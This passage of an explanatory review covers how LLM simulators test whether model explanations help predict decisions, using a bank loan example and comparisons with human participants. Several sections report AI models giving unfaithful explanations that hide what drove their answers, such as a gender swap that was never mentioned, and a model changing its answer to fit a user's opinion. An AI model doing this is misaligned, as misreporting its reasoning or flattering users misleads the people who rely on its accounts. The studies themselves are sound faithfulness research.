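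The explanations still sometimes misled the simulators. GPT-5.2's explanation for one moral decision was that it doesn't take active steps that cause harm. When the researchers swapped the genders in the story, its answer was to take such a step, although its explanations never mentioned gender. An average gain can hide such failures, which a bank would want to know about before relying on a model's explanation of why it refused someone.

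### Weak and strong simulators

Whether an explanation helps can depend on the simulator. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used a program that looks for unexpected behavior in language models and edits the prompts to find its cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. The code named two values "max" and "min", although its results could be higher than "max". When the program renamed the values "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

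Such experiments supply the right answers for a counterfactual test. The simulator reads the original conversation and predicts whether an edit would change the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues count the correct answer as yes if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15 points.

They trained two models on the program's findings to improve how the models explained their own behavior, then tested the explanations on five simulators. Before training, the explanations didn't help any of the simulators. After training, they helped the weak simulators and hurt the strong ones. The trained models gave specific, confident explanations that were often wrong. Strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

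A researcher using only a weak simulator would have concluded that the training worked, while one using only a strong simulator would have concluded that it did harm. Neither result shows what would happen with people. A clerk who knows lending well may resemble the strong simulator and a new clerk the weak one, but confirming this would require testing clerks.

The untrained models' explanations did not help here, whereas Mayne and colleagues found gains for every model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the task may explain the difference, since they studied mistakes and odd behavior in open-ended conversations, while Mayne and colleagues studied decisions based on structured information. They also found no sign that a model has special knowledge of itself. After training on the same data about one model's behavior, a different model predicted that behavior as well as the model itself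 did.

In the same test, none of three tools that researchers use to read a language model's internal activity improved the predictions of Claude Opus 4.8. Results were similar with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as simulators. The tools changed individual predictions, but the improvements and the new errors roughly cancelled out.

### Training a model to be predictable

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses the simulator to train the model as well as to test it. The model answers two versions of a question and writes out its reasoning. The simulator reads the reasoning for one version and predicts the answer to the other. Training then encourages reasoning that led to a correct prediction and discourages reasoning that didn't. When the prediction is wrong, the model also tries to rewrite its reasoning so that the simulator predicts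 correctly.

In one set of questions, the first version contained a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and the second did not. To predict the second answer, the simulator has to infer whether the cue affected the first. Training raised the simulator's score by about 35 points on a measure that rewards detecting the cue's influence and penalizes false alarms. After training, one model wrote that it was changing its answer to fit the user's opinion.

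On more varied pairs of questions, the gain was only about 2 points, and not all of it came from the reasoning. Hase and Potts also ran a simulator that saw the model's answers but not its reasoning. On two of the four main datasets for this test, that simulator improved too, because training had made the answers easier to predict. Without this baseline, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from better explanations.

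Their choice of questions also addresses the shortcut Poché and colleagues describe. They kept only the varied pairs where the simulator and the model gave different answers to the second question. A simulator that predicted its own answer would then be wrong about the model, so it had to use clues in the reasoning to predict correctly. Other researchers could select test items the same way.

Training against a simulator improved the score with cues, and the improvement extended to new cues. It was much smaller for cues that argued against an answer, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Because this training rewards whatever helps the simulator, human participants are needed to test whether people would find the new reasoning more useful.

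### How simulators compare with people

Chen, Johnson and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison here, although their simulators were small trained models, not language models. They took one set of human results from Hase and Bansal and ran two studies of their own with 20 crowdworkers per group. People judged whether increasing one feature would raise the model's output in the first study, and whether the model's training data contained a particular error in the second.

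The table shows accuracy. For the first two tasks, the simulators had learned from 16 examples, about as many as the people saw.

| Task | Information provided | Simulator | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of increasing a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | No explanation | 55.6% | 48.6% |
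| | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Detect an error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Model's output only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulators correctly identified the explanations that helped people most, but were far more accurate than people. On the second task, LIME raised the simulator's accuracy by 39 points and people's by 21. Some crowdworkers learned to use LIME well and others didn't, which a simulator's score can't show.

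Small differences between simulators' scores are less reliable. On the second task, the three weakest conditions are in the same order for simulators and people. But when the simulators learned from 1,000 examples, they scored higher with SHAP than with GAM, and higher with either than with no explanation, which is the reverse of the order for people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise relying only on large, statistically significant differences.

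The first comparison is also inexact because the tests differed. The human figures match Hase and Bansal's results for the income data, which combine forward and counterfactual tests. The simulator was given only a forward test, along with the explanation for each input whose output it had to predict. Students in Hase and Bansal's forward test were not shown that explanation.

Evidence on whether language models can simulate human participants is mixed. Mills and colleagues describe GPT-4's results as broadly consistent with human evaluation, but report some disagreements and advise against replacing people. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the task was to judge what an explanation implied, and a model can match people more easily on that than on predictions that draw on everything a person knows.

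The least encouraging comparison comes from Hong and Roth's January study. GPT-4's explanations raised language model judges' accuracy by about 15 to 30 points but people's accuracy by only 2. The judges and people made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement on these yes-or-no questions. A researcher who tested only language models would have reported a large effect that the human participants did not show.

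Such a gap could plausibly arise because a simulator has the whole prompt available when it answers, whereas Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember 16 examples. It also doesn't get tired or skip explanations that look tedious. A simulator's score is therefore better evidence of what information an explanation contains than of what a person will get from it.

### Checks before relying on a simulator

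Suppose the bank uses a language model to assess loans and wants to know whether its written reasoning helps people predict its decisions. It runs a counterfactual test with an LLM simulator and gets these invented results:

| What the simulator reads in addition to the application and decision | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% |
| Another model's reasoning for the same decision | 75% |
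| The loan model's own reasoning | 78% |

The first row is the no-explanation baseline, so the explanation effect is 78 − 66 = 12 points. The simulator, the test items and the rest of the prompt have to stay the same in every row.

The second row is a leakage baseline. Another model's reasoning can contain useful facts about the application, but it can't show how the loan model used them. This baseline accounts for 9 of the 12 points, leaving 3 that are specific to the loan model. For a test with hidden class names, the bank should instead use Poché and colleagues' baseline, which reveals only what the labels mean.

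If the loan model's own reasoning had made no difference to the simulator's predictions, the bank would also need to check that the simulator can use an explanation. It could build a simple loan model with a known rule, such as refusing applicants who missed two payments and earn under $40,000, and put that rule in the simulator's prompt. A simulator that still predicts this model badly isn't suitable for the test.

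The bank should run every test with several simulators of different strengths and from different developers, and report each simulator's results separately. An average could hide the fact that an explanation helps weak simulators but misleads strong ones. But agreement between simulators doesn't show that they resemble people. Three of the four simulators in Poché and colleagues' study agreed on about 85% of predictions, possibly because they solved the task in the same way.

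The bank can find out whether the results apply to clerks only by testing some clerks. It should give them a random selection of the same items, with and without the reasoning, and compare the reasoning's effect on the clerks with its effect on the simulator. Raw agreement between clerks and simulator is harder to interpret, because if each predicts 80% of yes-or-no decisions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the decisions.

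A human subsample can be smaller than a full study if the simulated effect is large. With 32 predictions per person, and the same formula and within-person correlation as before, the bank would need about 26 clerks per group to detect a rise from 65% to 75%, and about 110 per group to detect a rise to 70%. If the simulated gain is only 3 points, checking it on people would take a larger study than the one the simulator was supposed to replace.

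The bank's test with clerks should include at least one explanation that scored well with the simulator and one that scored badly. If it includes only the one that scored well, the bank can't find out whether the other would have helped clerks. The bank should also repeat the check when it changes the task, the type of explanation or the intended users, since a simulator that ranks feature attributions correctly for loan clerks may not do so for written reasoning or for customers.
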